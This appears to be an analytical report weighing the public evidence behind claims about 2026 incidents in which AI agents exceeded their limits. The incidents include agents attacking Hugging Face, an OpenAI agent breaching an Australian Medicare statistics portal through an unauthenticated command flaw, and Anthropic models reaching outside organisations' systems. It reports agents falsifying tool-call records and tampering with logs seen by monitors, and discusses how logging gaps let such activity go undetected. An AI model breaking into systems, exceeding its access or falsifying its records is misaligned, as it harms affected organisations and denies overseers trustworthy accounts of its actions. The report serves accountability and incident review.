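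Hugging Face reported no tampering with its public models. Anyone who downloaded a model before the attack can partly check this claim without seeing any logs, by comparing their copy's hash with that of the current file. Matching hashes show that the current file is the same as the downloaded copy. If the hashes differ, the model's owner has to confirm the change, because owners also make legitimate updates. Ruling out a temporary change still depends on Hugging Face's records.

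The claim also doesn't cover everything public on the site. According to OpenAI, agents used a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which triggered an automated test that ran their code. OpenAI says the proposal was closed without a merge, a release or a deployment to production. Hugging Face can check for a merge in the repository's history, where a normal merge would appear as a new commit. To rule out a deployment by another route, it would also need its deployment logs.

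### Whether the agents altered the logs

Many of these findings rely partly on OpenAI's records of its agents, so it matters whether the agents changed those records. OpenAI says that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that no attempt it observed to manipulate their tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the 96 or more transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls. These transcripts contradict the statement unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the researchers, or OpenAI hadn't observed those cases when it wrote the statement.

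The words "that we observed" also limit the claim, because OpenAI would be least likely to observe a successfully hidden attempt.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

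The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, it got into the Medicare portal after finding that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

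An earlier article, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 4 am in eastern Australia is 6 pm the previous day in UTC. An investigator who searched the server's log for 18 June in local time would have missed the access.

Services Australia did not notice the incident. OpenAI's security team searched through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips, and staff read the message the next afternoon.

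According to the email, OpenAI's review found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials", or that it deleted data or set up continuing access to the server. OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence.

The harness record is good evidence of what the agent read, because information normally reaches a model through tool output. If the record of this run is complete, a reviewer can read everything the server sent back. The settings files need particular care because they often contain passwords. A command could also have sent data from the server to another address without printing it, so the reviewer has to check the commands as well as their output.

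The same record is weaker evidence that the agent did not delete anything or set up continuing access, since a script could do either without the record showing it. The test file proves that the agent could write to the server. Investigators need the server's own logs and files to find out what changed there.

#### What the government could check

Services Australia began by confirming that the flaw was real, which it did on 15 September with help from its security testers. This showed that the access OpenAI described was possible, but not what the agent had done with it in June. To find that out, forensic investigators, assisted by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, had to search records that were almost three months old.

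The delay could easily have destroyed evidence. If the portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, as CloudTrail's Event history does, the entries from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, six days after staff read the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between its discovery and the email to "validating and investigating the facts". Before finishing that work, OpenAI could have sent a warning to preserve the logs.

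On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence then available showed "no broader compromise" of the network. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The answer affects how reliable his first statement is, because searching the server's logs afterward helps only if the server recorded the agent's commands.

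The agent's test file could serve as a positive control. OpenAI's record of the run should show when the agent created the file, so investigators could check whether the server's logs also recorded its creation.

A better reason to believe that the agent saw no patient records is that, according to ITPro, the portal doesn't contain any. It is a standalone system that researchers normally use for aggregate statistics. If ITPro is right and the agent never left the server, it can't have read patient records, whatever the logs missed. To confirm this, the government would need a reliable list of what the server held in June and evidence that the agent could not have used the server to reach other Medicare systems.

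The government and OpenAI agree on patient records, but their accounts may not be independent, because OpenAI said it was giving the affected organisations technical information for their investigations.

The government also described the agent's contact with three other sites, including that of the Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called these interactions "entirely normal" and said the agent had accessed only public information. The later timeline includes the failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. Marles may well be right that the agent obtained nothing private, but the attempt is hard to describe as normal, and evidence that no private data left a site does not rule out an attempt to take it.

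#### What became public in November

On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

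Albanese told reporters there was a "clear indication" that nobody's personal details had been obtained. This is more confident than OpenAI's "no evidence", but without the findings outsiders can't tell what the indication was. The emails and text messages tabled on 23 November don't identify it either. They are good evidence of when officials and OpenAI learned of the access, but they are not a log of what the agent did.

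One recommendation is that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. This could help preserve logs, but an affected organisation would still need to have recorded the right events.

The lack of a police case also doesn't show that the police looked into the incident and found no offence. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

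### Counts that look complete

An organisation's count of the systems its agents reached may be incomplete, though readers may assume that there were no others. According to Sibenco's summary of that summer's incidents, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests in which the models had unintended internet access. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

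If the fourth incident happened before the July disclosure, reviewers may have missed it in the first review because the run was outside the set they searched, or because they searched the run without recognising what the agent had done. These cases need different remedies, and reviewers can tell which applies by checking whether the run was in the original set and, if it was, repeating the original search on it.

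A review that found three of four known incidents would have an estimated detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% because the sample is so small. That range assumes that the four incidents are typical, but incidents that no review has yet found may be harder to detect.

Readers could similarly mistake a list in OpenAI's August report for a complete account of the outside systems that the company's agents had entered that summer. The list describes outside companies whose systems or accounts the agents used in the attack on Hugging Face. It does not mention the Medicare portal, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August. The omission fits the report's scope, because the portal had nothing to do with Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to ITPro.

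OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, but this number may also be a minimum. The agents' control script made each machine it ran on upload a file about itself, and the confirmed total rose as more files arrived. If OpenAI relied on these files for its count, the 41 would not include any machine that ran the agents' code but did not upload a file.

### The claims compared

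| Claim | Who holds the main records | Independent evidence | Verdict on public evidence | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other workload ran the substituted image | OpenAI | None cited | Undecidable | Downloads listed by image hash, from a log the agents could not alter |
| No impact on OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI | None cited for this claim | Undecidable | Every use of the stolen secrets until OpenAI replaced them |
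| No wider effect on Organization 1 | Organization 1 | None cited | Undecidable | A finding by the service from its own logs |
| Modal's platform was not compromised | Modal | None cited | Undecidable | Logs from the machines beneath the container |
| No tampering with Hugging Face's public models | Hugging Face | Copies that users downloaded before the attack | Supported for a model's current file if its hash matches; otherwise undecidable | Older hashes and a complete log of changes |
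| Observed tampering did not affect the logs used by graders and monitors | OpenAI | 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls | Contradicted if those logs are the transcripts and OpenAI had observed the cases | A comparison of the two sets of records |
| The agent accessed no patient records through the Medicare portal | OpenAI and Services Australia | The portal reportedly holds none | Undecidable, but very likely true | A list of the server's contents and its connections in June |
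| The agent deleted nothing from the portal and kept no access | OpenAI and Services Australia | Government forensic findings, unpublished | Undecidable | Server logs that also show the test file |
| No broader compromise of the Australian network | The Australian government | None published | Undecidable | The forensic findings and the logs behind them |
| Anthropic's models breached only three organisations, if readers take the July figure as a full count | Anthropic | The affected organisations' own logs | Contradicted if the fourth incident had already happened | Network logs for every test run |
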